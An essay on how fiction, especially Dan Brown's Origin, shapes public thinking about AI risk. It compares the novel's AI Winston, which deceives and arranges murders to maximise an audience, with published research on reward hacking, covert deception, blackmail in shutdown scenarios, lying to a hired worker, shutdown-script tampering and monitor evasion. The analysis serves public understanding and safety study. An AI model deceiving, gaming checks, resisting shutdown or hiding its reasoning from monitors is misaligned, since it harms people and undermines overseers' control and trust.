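# Fiction and public thinking about AI risk: Dan Brown's Origin and other stories of superintelligence

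## Superintelligence, AI risk and a short history of machines in fiction

Many people first met the idea of a machine cleverer than its makers in a novel, a film or a television series. Scholars disagree about whether this popular fiction helps or harms public thinking about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The disagreement matters in practice because governments and companies are now deciding how to build and restrain such machines, and the public is already familiar with films such as *The Terminator* (1984).

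Fiction about AI has a large audience. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. It also cites a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19% had seen none of several AI films, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. The 58% figure combines fiction with social media, so it probably overstates what films alone contribute.

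Dan Brown's thriller *Origin* (2017) is a useful test case because its courteous and helpful AI arranges the murder of the man who built it. The novel also combines two ideas that the technical literature usually treats separately: machines surpassing human intelligence and humans merging with machines.

### The terms

Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. A pocket calculator beats any accountant at long division, but it can only do arithmetic. A superintelligence would have a similar lead in law, chemistry, programming and persuasion. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, suggests that IQ scores would be meaningless for such a mind. The usual account of how one might arise goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" in which a very capable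 machine designs a better one, which then designs one better still.

Eden uses "superintelligence" more widely, to cover enhanced humans as well as machines, and complains that journalists confuse the two routes. Writers tend to describe the machine route as a catastrophe and the human route as a triumph over disease and ageing. Transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, belongs with the human route. For example, a transhumanist would welcome not only glasses that correct short sight but also an implant that let everyone see in the dark.

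Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. A cleaner asked to tidy a desk understands that the tax papers on it should not go in the bin. Software lacks this background understanding unless someone manages to build it in. When that fails, one result is specification gaming, which means meeting the literal terms of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, a child told to have no toys on the floor by supper might put them all in the bath.

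An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it serves almost any aim. For example, someone who wants to open a bakery and someone who wants to sail round the world may both start by saving money. Staying switched on might play the same role for an AI, since a system that has been shut down cannot finish any task. Eden cites the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that self-preservation may be a basic drive in such systems, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought it could emerge in a superintelligence without anyone programming it. Eden also remarks that Omohundro's argument depends on several assumptions, so it is best read as a prediction about some kinds of system.

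An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The term covers only losses that humanity can't recover from, like that of a farmer who has lost the harvest and eaten the seed corn, and so has nothing to plant in spring.

These ideas combine into an argument that AI could be dangerous without any human or machine being malicious. A very capable AI with a slightly wrong goal would pursue it to the letter. It would gather resources and resist interruption because both are useful, and people would come to harm because they were in the way, as worms do when someone lays a patio. Eden concludes that the risks of AI arise from indifference, and that nearly all careful writers on the subject reject the hostile robot uprising as fantasy. He was writing for a think tank that wanted policy makers to take the debate seriously, so he had some reason to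 stress how much these writers agree. Villains are much easier to write than indifferent machines, so the distinction between malice and indifference still matters a great deal for judging fiction.

### From *Frankenstein* to *Artificial*

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), a student assembles a living creature rather than a thinking machine. He abandons it in disgust, and it destroys the people he loves. Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) added machinery and the idea that it might evolve. The people of its imaginary country have wrecked their more recent inventions for fear that machines would one day rule them.

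Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, written in 1920, gave English the word "robot". It features a workforce of factory-made labourers instead of a lone creature, and they rebel and kill every human but one. Isaac Asimov named the fear behind such plots the "Frankenstein complex" and wrote against it. His robots obey built-in rules, the Three Laws of Robotics, which he set out in the story "Runaround" (1942). The trouble in his stories usually starts when the rules produce odd behaviour in a situation their designers did not foresee.

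By the 1960s the typical fictional AI was a computer that had no robot body and was in charge of something important. Alpha 60 governs a city in *Alphaville* (1965), and HAL 9000 runs a spaceship and murders most of its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American defence computer links up with its Soviet counterpart and uses nuclear missiles to blackmail both countries.

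*The Terminator* (1984) combined the military computer and the killer robot in one story and made the machines seem hateful. Its images remained so familiar that Eden was still complaining in 2016 about the habit of illustrating articles on AI with Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg face.

Fictional machines of the 2010s were more personable than earlier ones. In *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with his operating system, and in *Ex Machina* (2014), a robot charms a young programmer into helping it escape. The assistant in *Origin*, which gets its way by talking, belongs to this generation.

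*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025) has a similar plot to *Colossus*, with an AI that sets out to seize the world's nuclear arsenals. In Ray Nayler's novel *Where the Axe Is Buried* (2025), European countries have handed government to AI prime ministers, and an autocrat stays in power by repeatedly moving his mind into a new body.

Luca Guadagnino's film *Artificial* (2026) portrays Sam Altman and the rise of his company OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, rather than an invented machine. Zacharek (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, found it both despairing and exhilarating. Amazon MGM Studios gave up the finished film, and Neon plans to release it in cinemas on 25 December, according to The Daily Beast's *Trumpy Billionaire Tried to Kill This Movie*. ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) reads the film as arguing that the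 danger of AI comes from the moral failures of the people who made it, which is roughly the idea Shelley began with.

### AI in late 2026

Some of what these stories imagined now exists. Anyone with a phone can hold a fluent conversation with a machine, as the characters do in *Her*. In tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and OpenAI lets only approved security customers use it. The same article reports that robots running a Google DeepMind model sort parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. AI also helps to build AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. It concluded that Anthropic now improves its models about twice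 as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI use accounts for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Both numbers are uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range for the first as 1.3 to 3 times, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Other inventions from these stories remain fictional. Nobody has built Skynet or can copy a human mind into a computer, and according to OpenAI, superintelligence does not exist yet either. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, treats superintelligence as something to prepare for and calls for agreed limits on how far it may surpass people. The statement also concedes that models have become harder to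 monitor as they have grown more capable.

### Three positions and four points of dispute

People who argue about such stories tend to hold one of three positions. Some think fiction misleads audiences by training them to look out for hateful robots, so that they fear the wrong thing or dismiss the real concern. Others think fiction helps, because a story can make an abstract danger clear to people who will never read a technical paper, and can do so early enough to matter. A third group thinks fiction changes few minds, because audiences know they are watching a film.

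*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) describes a direct disagreement in the academic literature about fiction's influence. Some writers see a strong and harmful effect, while the media scholar Jenny Kitzinger found that most people in her British research on biotechnology did not take science fiction films as a simple guide to what would really happen. The paper also covers the older idea that fiction can help, because a dystopia can warn a society about where it is heading. TheWrap's *'Artificial' Review* sees a benefit too, praising Guadagnino for turning an abstract doomsday into something tangible, though this is one critic's reaction and not evidence about audiences.

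A person can hold more than one of these views, depending on the work. Eden thinks some science fiction has contributed to the understanding of AI and its risks, but he blames blockbusters for much of the confusion. He objects in particular that sceptics attack a film's plot and believe they have refuted a scientific hypothesis.

The three camps disagree on four matters of fact, the most obvious being how accurate the stories are. *The Terminator* does badly by the standard of indifference without malice. *2001* and *Ex Machina* do better, and Eden singles them out as subtler and more rational. But the standard for accuracy changes as AI develops. Good's loop of machines improving machines was speculation when most of these works appeared. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, now thinks AI could fundamentally improve its own training methods as early as 2027, according to cash.ch's *OpenAI-Chefwissenschaftler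 schlägt gemeinsame Grenzen für KI vor*. A story in which this summer's chatbots brought down civilisation would still be wrong, at least on METR's assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

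The accuracy of the stories matters much less if they don't change what people believe. The polls show that many people have seen them, but exposure is a poor measure of persuasion. Kelley and colleagues also cite a 2018 Gallup survey in which 76% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on their lives. In the CBS poll two years earlier, about four in five people had seen at least one of the AI films on the list. Decades of stories about murderous computers had evidently not produced widespread dread of AI. This far from proves the films harmless, because nobody knows what the 76% would have been without them, and finding out takes experiments.

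Another worry is that stories of catastrophe crowd out other concerns. Vicsek and Pinter cite the science fiction scholar Isabella Hermann, who complains that the plot in which an AI develops a mind of its own draws attention away from harms that AI does today. They also worry about what they call the imagination gap, because 60 students interviewed in Budapest could describe bad AI futures vively but good ones only vaguely. If they are right, a film could do damage without changing anyone's forecast, by leaving people with no picture of a future worth working for. It is unclear whether these stories do draw attention away from present harms. Public concern may not be a fixed quantity, and someone whom a film has frightened about superintelligence might become more curious about what AI companies are doing now.

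The last dispute is over whether stories influence people with power. Kitzinger's sceptical findings concern ordinary audiences. Even if they are entirely right, a single story could still have large effects by influencing one official or engineer. Vicsek and Pinter draw on sociologists who argue that expectations about a new technology help to coordinate its developers and justify the path they choose, and that fearful expectations prompt caution and calls for regulation. If so, the stories that officials and developers grew up on matter a good deal. Checking this requires evidence of what they did and what they said influenced them, rather than an opinion survey. However, a person explaining a decision afterwards may mention a film because it makes a better anecdote than a briefing paper.

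## What the AI does in Origin, checked against AI safety research

### Kirsch, Winston and the killing in Bilbao

Edmond Kirsch, the inventor in *Origin*, is a billionaire computer scientist and a fierce atheist. He believes he has found out where life came from and where humanity is heading, and he plans to reveal both in a live broadcast from the Guggenheim Museum in Bilbao. Beforehand, he shows his work to three religious leaders at the monastery of Montserrat, and they leave badly shaken. They are the Catholic bishop Antonio Valdespino, the Jewish scholar Yehuda Köves and the Muslim scholar Syed al-Fadl.

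Guests at the museum wear headsets, and an AI called Winston guides them through the art. Kirsch built Winston, which has a British accent and a sense of humour. It gets on well with Robert Langdon, the Harvard symbologist who is the hero of several Brown thrillers and once taught Kirsch. Before Kirsch can reveal his discovery, a retired admiral named Luis Ávila shoots him dead on camera. Köves and al-Fadl also die. Ávila, who lost his family in a bombing, thinks he is acting for the Palmarian Church, a breakaway Catholic sect, on the orders of a senior figure called the Regent.

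Langdon goes on the run with Ambra Vidal, the museum's director and the fiancée of Spain's crown prince. They need a 47-character password to release the rest of the presentation, and Winston helps them. At one point, according to SuperSummary's study guide to *Origin*, Winston poses as museum security to lure the royal guards away. Meanwhile, an anonymous informant with the address monte@iglesia.org feeds leaks to the website ConspiracyNet, and suspicion falls on Bishop Valdespino and the palace. According to SuperSummary, the informant also emails a palace security officer and urges him to check the bishop's text messages.

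The pair find the password in a poem by William Blake and trace Winston to a former church in Barcelona that houses Kirsch's two-storey computer, E-Wave. According to SuperSummary, Winston says more than 200 million people are following the story. The recording then airs, ending with a forecast that humans will merge with technology.

The next morning Langdon works out that the informant was Winston. *Monte* is Spanish for hill and *iglesia* for church, and Kirsch had named his assistant after Winston Churchill. Winston confirms it over the phone, and Langdon then realises that Winston was also the Regent and had sent Ávila to kill Kirsch, its own maker. SoBrief's *Origin*, an online summary, adds that Winston gave Ávila fabricated evidence that Kirsch was behind the bombing, and that a faked phone call got Ávila on to the guest list. Winston's program overwrites itself at one o'clock that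 afternoon, as Kirsch had arranged.

### What Kirsch asked for, and how Winston defends the murders

SuperSummary paraphrases Kirsch's order in two ways. According to its chapter analysis, he told Winston to increase viewership without limiting how. According to its commentary on quotations from the novel, he wanted as large an audience as possible. An AI given the first order could stop once the audience had grown, but one given the second would never have a reason to stop. Kirsch doesn't ask for a killing in either version. He presumably left out limits because no human publicist would have needed to hear them.

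Winston defends its actions to Langdon in a late conversation. Kirsch was dying of cancer, and Winston claims to have "painlessly ended a dying man's suffering" to draw attention to his work. As a precedent, it shows Langdon John 3:16 on a phone screen and argues that God left his own son to suffer on the cross for hours. Winston says Köves and al-Fadl had to die because Valdespino had left a voicemail warning that they might make their own announcement before Kirsch could. It chose Ávila because his history of drug abuse made him exploitable, and because a churchgoing assassin would damage the Palmarian Church, an innocent organization that Kirsch had been fighting.

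Winston apologises only for Ávila's attack on Langdon. The AI had sent Ávila to the Sagrada Família and tipped off the police to wait at a service gate, so that they would catch him and his confession would attract still more viewers. Ávila jumped a fence instead, which Winston explains by saying, "Unlike machines, humans can be unpredictable."

Mercy could justify Kirsch's death at most. According to SuperSummary, Winston confirms that Kirsch was within days of death and ready to kill himself if necessary, but that isn't the same as agreeing to be assassinated, and the two clerics hadn't agreed to anything. Only publicity explains all three deaths, since each either drew viewers or removed a threat to the broadcast. This suggests that Winston's real goal was to gain an audience and that he talked about mercy to persuade Langdon.

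Langdon replies that Kirsch should have added a single line to the program: "Thou shalt not kill!"

### A worked example

One line may not have been enough, though Langdon thinks it would have been. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the planned broadcast would draw 20 million viewers with no deaths, while the murder plot would draw 300 million and three people would die. An AI that scores plans only by viewers would pick the murder plot, even with no grudge against anyone, because deaths don't affect the score.

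The natural fix is to subtract a penalty for each death. If the penalty is *p* million viewers, the murder plot scores 300 − 3*p*. That is lower than the planned broadcast's score of 20 only if *p* exceeds 280 ÷ 3, or about 93 million viewers per death.

| Plan | Viewers (millions) | Deaths | Score with no penalty | Score at 50 million per death | Score at 100 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
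| Planned broadcast | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Murder plot | 300 | 3 | 300 | 150 | 0 |

Even a penalty of 50 million viewers per death doesn't stop the AI from choosing murder. A penalty of 100 million does, but only because the murders would draw a small enough audience. If they would draw 600 million people, the plot scores 300 million after the penalty and the AI chooses it again. Preventing the murders would then take a penalty of about 193 million per death. Whoever sets the penalty has to do so before knowing how much attention a murder might attract.

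The penalty also covers only the deaths the AI forecasts, and more may follow. Winston planned three deaths, but Ávila also killed two guards and fell to his own death while fighting Langdon, bringing the total to six. At 60 million per death, the plan with three deaths scores 120 million and goes ahead. If Winston had foreseen all six, the plan would have scored −60 million and Winston would have stuck to the broadcast. An AI that is overconfident about its own plans is therefore more dangerous than we would expect from its penalty.

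Langdon's commandment is a flat ban, so no audience would be large enough to justify an exception. But someone would still have to define killing. Winston acts by sending messages and moving money, so a rule that didn't cover hiring a killer would have allowed the whole plot. The rule would also have to account for risk, since any large event carries a small chance that someone will die. And it would prevent only the murders. If a faked kidnapping would draw 250 million viewers with nobody hurt, an AI that counts only viewers would choose that instead.

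The blog post *Origin–Dan Brown Takes on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) observes that Winston seems to lack Asimov's Three Laws, and that people building real AI were not programming them in either. Several companies now write down principles in ordinary English and train their models to follow them. This training makes the desired behavior more likely, but it does not provide the kind of guarantee built into the circuits of Asimov's robots.

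### Where the experiments support Brown

Brown was right to make the harmful plan serve the maker's own goal. Researchers now regularly see small versions of this. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, June 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3 model cheated on difficult programming tasks that were scored automatically. In one task, o3 had to write faster code. It searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring program had already worked out, returned that answer, and disabled the timer. METR found this kind of cheating in 39 of 128 runs on one set of tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on another. The most likely explanation is that the model could see exactly how the first set was scored.

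METR then asked o3 whether its cheating had matched what the user wanted, and it answered no all ten times. Winston similarly can discuss scripture and ethics fluently, so ignorance of what people think about murder doesn't explain its actions. But the code o3 handed in was not really faster, whereas Winston does win a real audience for Kirsch's message. The murder plot is therefore an imperfect case of specification gaming. Winston is perhaps better described as an AI that mostly achieved its maker's purpose but violated limits he had not stated.

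*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li and colleagues, December 2025) tests a situation close to this. In its 40 workplace scenarios, an AI agent must carry out several steps and hit a performance target, much as Winston must attract viewers. Each scenario has one version in which the instructions push the agent to break a rule and another in which the only pressure comes from the target. Across twelve models, the rate of violations ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%. This range suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on how a company trains its model, which counts against any reading of *Origin* in which a capable AI with a target must turn out like Winston.

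Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published another case in February 2026. Its Vending-Bench simulation puts a model in charge of a vending machine business for a year, with 500 simulated dollars to start and an instruction to do whatever it takes to maximise the final balance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about 8,000 dollars on average, a record at the time. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it, lied to suppliers about its dealings with their competitors, and organised price-fixing with rival machines. The instruction weakens the comparison with Winston, because "whatever it takes" comes close to permission and Kirsch gave no such permission. The comparison is also weaker because the model seems to have realised that it was in a simulation, where cheating an imaginary customer of a few dollars is arguably part of the game.

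Brown also hides Winston's deception behind good manners, which is cleverer than what most films do. Winston really does help Langdon. The recording will never go out unless Langdon finds the password, so the same goal that led Winston to have Kirsch shot also makes it an excellent guide. Nothing in its behaviour towards Langdon would have given it away, except perhaps its eagerness to blame the palace.

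OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, looked for a mild form of this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They counted "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The rate for o3 was 13% across their test environments. Training the model to read and reason about a set of principles against deception cut the rate to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer, so some of the improvement may come from the model behaving better when it recognises a test. None of the models did anything on the scale of Winston, who keeps up two false identities and a friendly manner while deceiving an assassin, a royal household and the world's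 press. The laboratory cases are mostly short episodes of dishonesty within a single task.

The best-known experiment comes much closer to the novel's plot. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at an imaginary firm. Each model learned from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. In the main version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In a harsher version, the executive was trapped in a server room with dangerously little oxygen. The model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services, though its instructions said to do this only for false alarms. Most of the models cancelled the call in at least some runs, leaving him to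 die.

The researchers also tested a remedy much like Langdon's. When they reran the blackmail scenario with explicit instructions, including one not to jeopardise human safety, the blackmail rate fell a great deal but didn't reach zero. So "Thou shalt not kill" would probably have been worth adding to Winston's program, but Kirsch shouldn't have relied on it to keep him safe.

Lynch and colleagues admit that these scenarios are highly artificial. They deliberately closed off the harmless options, so that a model had to choose between failing and doing harm. They also placed the affair and the shutdown plan side by side in a handful of emails, and they acknowledge that this may have had a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which the model treats such prominent details as being there for a reason. A model trained on thousands of thrillers may continue the scenario as a thriller would. Claude Opus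 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test, so it wasn't only playing along. The experiment doesn't show how often such a situation would arise in an ordinary office, and the team reported no evidence of this behaviour in real use.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, makes a broader objection. It compares research on scheming AI with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, when enthusiastic scientists read too much into striking anecdotes. It calls for proper control conditions and less talk of what a model "wants". This criticism applies more to the blackmail results than to METR's, because a model that disabled a timer did so whatever its motive, while the word "blackmail" implies one. Anthropic has since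 reported that its newer models almost never blackmail anyone in this test. That is encouraging, although companies can train against a famous scenario more easily than against one that nobody has written yet.

Brown's third good guess was that an AI without a body would act through people. The AI recruited Ávila with only some messages, some money and a false story. The classic real example is from 2023, when testers working with OpenAI asked GPT-4 to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit, who jokingly asked whether it was a robot, and it claimed to have a visual impairment. A human researcher operated the website for GPT-4 and gave it some help, so the episode shows little about whether it could have done this independently. But it does show that, six years after *Origin* appeared, a model could come up with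 a useful lie to tell a hired stranger.

### The inventor, the computer and the missing testers

The novel is much weaker on where such a machine would come from. Kirsch is so far ahead of everyone else that Mateo Valero, the director of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, expects his colleagues to accuse Langdon of inventing the whole story. The leading models of the 2020s have come from companies with large staffs and computing bills, and rivals have usually caught up within months. A lone genius could not easily build one in secret. The novel is still partly right, because companies do use models internally before the public hears of them, and outsiders see only part of the evidence, as the redactions in METR's October report on Anthropic showed.

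The lone inventor also makes the problem look like a character flaw. SuperSummary blames Kirsch's extremism and argues that a temperate, wise man would have seen the danger of a machine with no code of ethics. But the companies whose models cheated and blackmailed in these experiments employ specialists in this problem, and had already trained their models to behave well. Kirsch forgot to set any limits, while real developers face the harder problem that the limits they set hold imperfectly, which a wiser inventor would not have solved.

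The novel's other shortcut is E-Wave, which joins a conventional supercomputer to a quantum one. Kirsch arrives at the design by studying nature. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to speed up certain calculations, such as simulating molecules, but no one has shown that they make a machine generally intelligent. Today's language models run on ordinary silicon chips and get their abilities from training on enormous quantities of text and other data. *Artificial Intelligence as the New Architect* (Hari Priya, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes Winston's design as rooted in deep learning, the method behind these models. That would make Winston more realistic, but the plot presents the hardware as the marvel.

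Winston's hardware changes what kind of danger the reader imagines. Winston runs on one machine in a glass-walled room, and Valero can walk to the power room and switch it off. A trained model is a large file that anyone with enough suitable chips can run once they have a copy, so switching off one computer does not stop copies running elsewhere.

Nobody seems to have tested Winston before it took charge of a world event. Valero, who runs the building that housed it, reflects after the deletion that he will never know Winston. A modest trial might have exposed the plan if testers had given Winston an imaginary client with a lecture to promote and read the options it considered. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used a second AI to read the written reasoning of a model that had learned to cheat at programming. The second AI caught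 about 95% of the cheating when it could see the reasoning and about 60% when it could see only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the model for thinking openly about cheating, it went on cheating and stopped mentioning it. Even so, Ávila's payments and the Regent's messages were actions that somebody with access to Winston's records and a reason to look could have found.

### Winston's self-deletion and the praise for it

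Winston accepts its own end without complaint, which is odd for an AI that has just had three people killed to achieve its goal. In Brown's text, Kirsch had programmed it to delete itself at one in the afternoon on the day after his death. By arranging Kirsch's murder for the night of the broadcast, Winston also brought forward its own deletion. An AI with the instrumental goal of staying switched on would have tried to keep Kirsch alive as long as possible. If Kirsch asked for as many viewers as possible, Winston also had a reason to keep running, because it could have attracted more the following week.

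Shutdown experiments suggest that this calm is quite possible but not typical. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had models solve a series of simple maths problems on a computer (*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, 2025). Partway through, the models received a message that the machine would shut down when they asked for the next problem. Some models edited or disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish. In the first trials, o3 did this in 79 out of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 out of 100. Palisade later tested more models and found a rate of 97% in one arrangement.

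In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous. The models had been told to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown, but not which took priority. When the researchers specified that the shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. Palisade later found that clearer wording greatly reduced the resistance but did not always eliminate it. On this evidence, the models were probably trying to complete a task rather than preserve themselves, and many other models allowed the shutdown. This motive would still be a problem in Winston's case, because it can never finish the task of reaching "as large an audience as possible".

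In *Transhuman Perspective of Machine's (Artificial Intelligence) Identity in Brown's Origin*, Dur-e-Shahwar, Imtiaz and Azam (2024) take a much kinder view of the deletion. They use discourse analysis, which examines how people or characters build an identity through language. They note that Winston says "I" and "we", reassures Langdon, and jokes that it will leave world domination to somebody else. They then compare its conduct with three ideas from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In their reading, Winston counts as a superintelligence because of its speed and command of data. It illustrates the problem of alignment because it stays loyal to Kirsch's vision after his death while lying to everybody else. They also consider it posthuman because it appears to understand emotion and morality and, finally, to sacrifice itself.

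The study is right that loyalty to a maker's goal can coexist with manipulation, and that friendly and dangerous systems may look much alike. Its case that Winston is superintelligent is weaker. The main example is that Winston runs the museum event, but a good events manager could do much of that. Winston also fails to plan for a trained naval officer climbing a fence, which an intelligence far beyond the best humans might have done. The study also omits two of Bostrom's ideas that fit the plot better. One is "perverse instantiation", in which an AI satisfies its stated goal in a way that violates what its makers meant. The other is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it is strong enough to stop cooperating.

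Dur-e-Shahwar and colleagues praise the deletion as a protective measure. They argue that by programming it, Kirsch made sure Winston would not stray from its purpose, and so dealt with Bostrom's worry about controlling such systems in the long run. But the deletion came too late to prevent the murders of Kirsch, Köves and al-Fadl. Kirsch's own death started the timer, so the deletion could not stop the AI from killing its maker, which is the most important case for a safeguard to cover. It also did nothing about straying from a purpose, because Winston committed the murders in pursuit of that purpose.

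The study also treats the deletion as both Kirsch's programming and Winston's self-sacrifice, but it can't easily be both. There was no sacrifice if a timer erased Winston regardless of its wishes, and if Winston could have refused, Kirsch had no safeguard beyond its willingness to cooperate. Hari Priya and colleagues have the same difficulty when they write that the deletion feels like a sacrifice and gives Winston dignity. They add that Winston works within built-in ethical rules, which is hard to reconcile with three contract killings.

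The deletion does destroy evidence, because the overwriting leaves no recoverable record of Winston's messages and tasks. Valero believes Langdon but doubts that anyone else will. He shuts down E-Wave, at least until he has some answers, and Langdon smashes the phone on which Winston confessed. An investigator would want the system to stop acting but keep its records. Brown's ending is tidy because the danger disappears with the only machine capable of it. But the Palmarians have been blamed for murders they had no part in, and Langdon and Valero, who know better, have no proof. Dur-e-Shahwar and colleagues even repeat Winston's version of events when they refer to "Bishop Valdespino's role in the murder of Kirsch", although Valdespino had no role in it.

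## Origin on God and the merger of humans with machines, and what readers took from it

Bishop Valdespino wanted to keep Kirsch's recording from the public, and he and the other two clerics had urged Kirsch not to release it. In chapter 94, he considers its forecast of humanity's future far more dangerous than its account of life's origin. Zwart (2020), in *From Decline of the West to Dawn of Day*, a philosophical reading of the novel, goes further and argues that the account of life's origin hardly disturbed the clerics. This exaggerates, because Valdespino also considers that account blasphemous and ruinous. But Zwart is right that the book's subject gradually changes from science against religion to humans against technology.

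### Life in a simulated flask

Kirsch starts from a real 1953 experiment, in which Stanley Miller and Harold Urey recreated the supposed chemistry of the early Earth in glassware to see whether the ingredients of life would form. Scientists who re-examined the sealed vials in 2007 found many more amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, than Miller had noticed, but nothing alive. Kirsch decides that the experiment needed more time, so he simulates the mixture on E-Wave and speeds up the simulation.

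Kirsch then adds entropy to the model, the tendency of energy to spread out and of ordered things to fall apart. Living things seem to defy this tendency because they are highly ordered. Kirsch argues that an ordered thing can survive because it spreads energy faster than a disordered one would. A tree scatters the energy in sunlight, and a forest scatters more of it than one tree, so anything that spreads energy can spread more by copying itself. In the model, DNA eventually forms and Darwinian evolution begins. Kirsch concludes, "We exist with or without God."

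The model can't support that conclusion. A simulation of chemistry can show at most that life could have started this way, and it has no bearing on who, if anyone, made the laws of chemistry. Brown seems to see part of the problem. Langdon doubts that the recording will change many believers' minds, since they have already disregarded plenty of scientific evidence.

The entropy argument comes from the physicist Jeremy England, whom Brown names in the novel. England studies how lifeless matter starts to behave in lifelike ways. Such matter might, for example, copy itself or respond to its surroundings as though it were predicting them, he says in Jewish Review of Books' *Torah and the Thermodynamics of Life*. According to a notice on England's website, which Zwart quotes, Brown did not consult England or get his consent to use his name.

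England (2017) replied in the *Wall Street Journal* nine days after the novel came out, in an article titled *Dan Brown Can't Cite Me to Disprove God*. He declined to argue about the physics because he thought the book described it too vaguely to contain any real science. He objected to the attitude of his fictional double, who leaves the spiritual implications to clerics and philosophers. England, an observant Jew, found that lack of interest disappointing. He wrote that equations can explain how an aeroplane stays up but not the awe of flying above the clouds, and that no experiment could disprove the God of Abraham.

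This defence works only for beliefs that make no testable claims. England accepts that science can dispute what some believers say, such as those who can't reconcile their faith with dinosaurs. A commentary in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2017) made a similar distinction from a Catholic perspective, explaining that the Church does not read the first creation story in Genesis as history or science. Kirsch's simulation would therefore embarrass people who do read it that way, but they are only some of the believers he hopes to convert.

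### The forecast

E-Wave isn't powerful enough to simulate all of evolution, so Kirsch borrows tweening, a shortcut used by animators. An artist draws a few key frames, and a computer fills in the pictures between them. In chapter 95, Kirsch's key frames are genomes of chimpanzees, Neanderthals and other relatives of modern humans. E-Wave fills the gaps, finds a pattern in the growth of intelligence, adds a model of today's world and continues into the future. Kirsch compares this to hearing "two, four, six, eight" and replying "ten".

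Tweening works because the artist has drawn the frames at both ends, but nobody has drawn the frame for 2050. Kirsch's series 2, 4, 6, 8 could also continue with a number other than 10. The formula 2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4) gives those four numbers when *n* runs from 1 to 4, because one of the brackets is zero each time, but at *n* = 5 it gives 34. Ten is the sensible guess only if the simplest rule keeps holding, and a new kind of intelligence is a good reason to doubt that it will. Langdon is also doubtful at first, thinking that a thousand things could be wrong with the data.

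E-Wave presents its result as a chart of the dominant forms of life on Earth. A black bubble, tiny in 2000, covers more than a quarter of the screen by the time of the broadcast and swallows the blue bubble of humanity by 2050. Kirsch then says that the human race "as we know it" will be gone in fifty years, which means 2067 if counted from the year of publication. The novel therefore gives two possible dates for the merger. Kirsch first says that the newcomer "erased us", then corrects himself and says that it absorbs us. When he zooms in, the black bubble is actually purple, a blend of the two.

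Kirsch counts technology as a new, seventh kingdom of life, which he calls the Technium. Brown credits the idea in chapter 96, where Langdon remembers it from a TED Talk by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, and Kirsch admits that many people predicted this kingdom before he modelled it. Zwart traces the word "Technium" to Kelly's book *What Technology Wants* (2010), where it means the whole interconnected system of technology.

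Kirsch takes the comparison with living things rather literally. He says the fax machine went the way of the dodo, while the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* sprouted digital feet and survived. But fax machines did not reproduce; companies made them until customers stopped buying them. Kirsch's chart has no separate bubble for these companies and customers.

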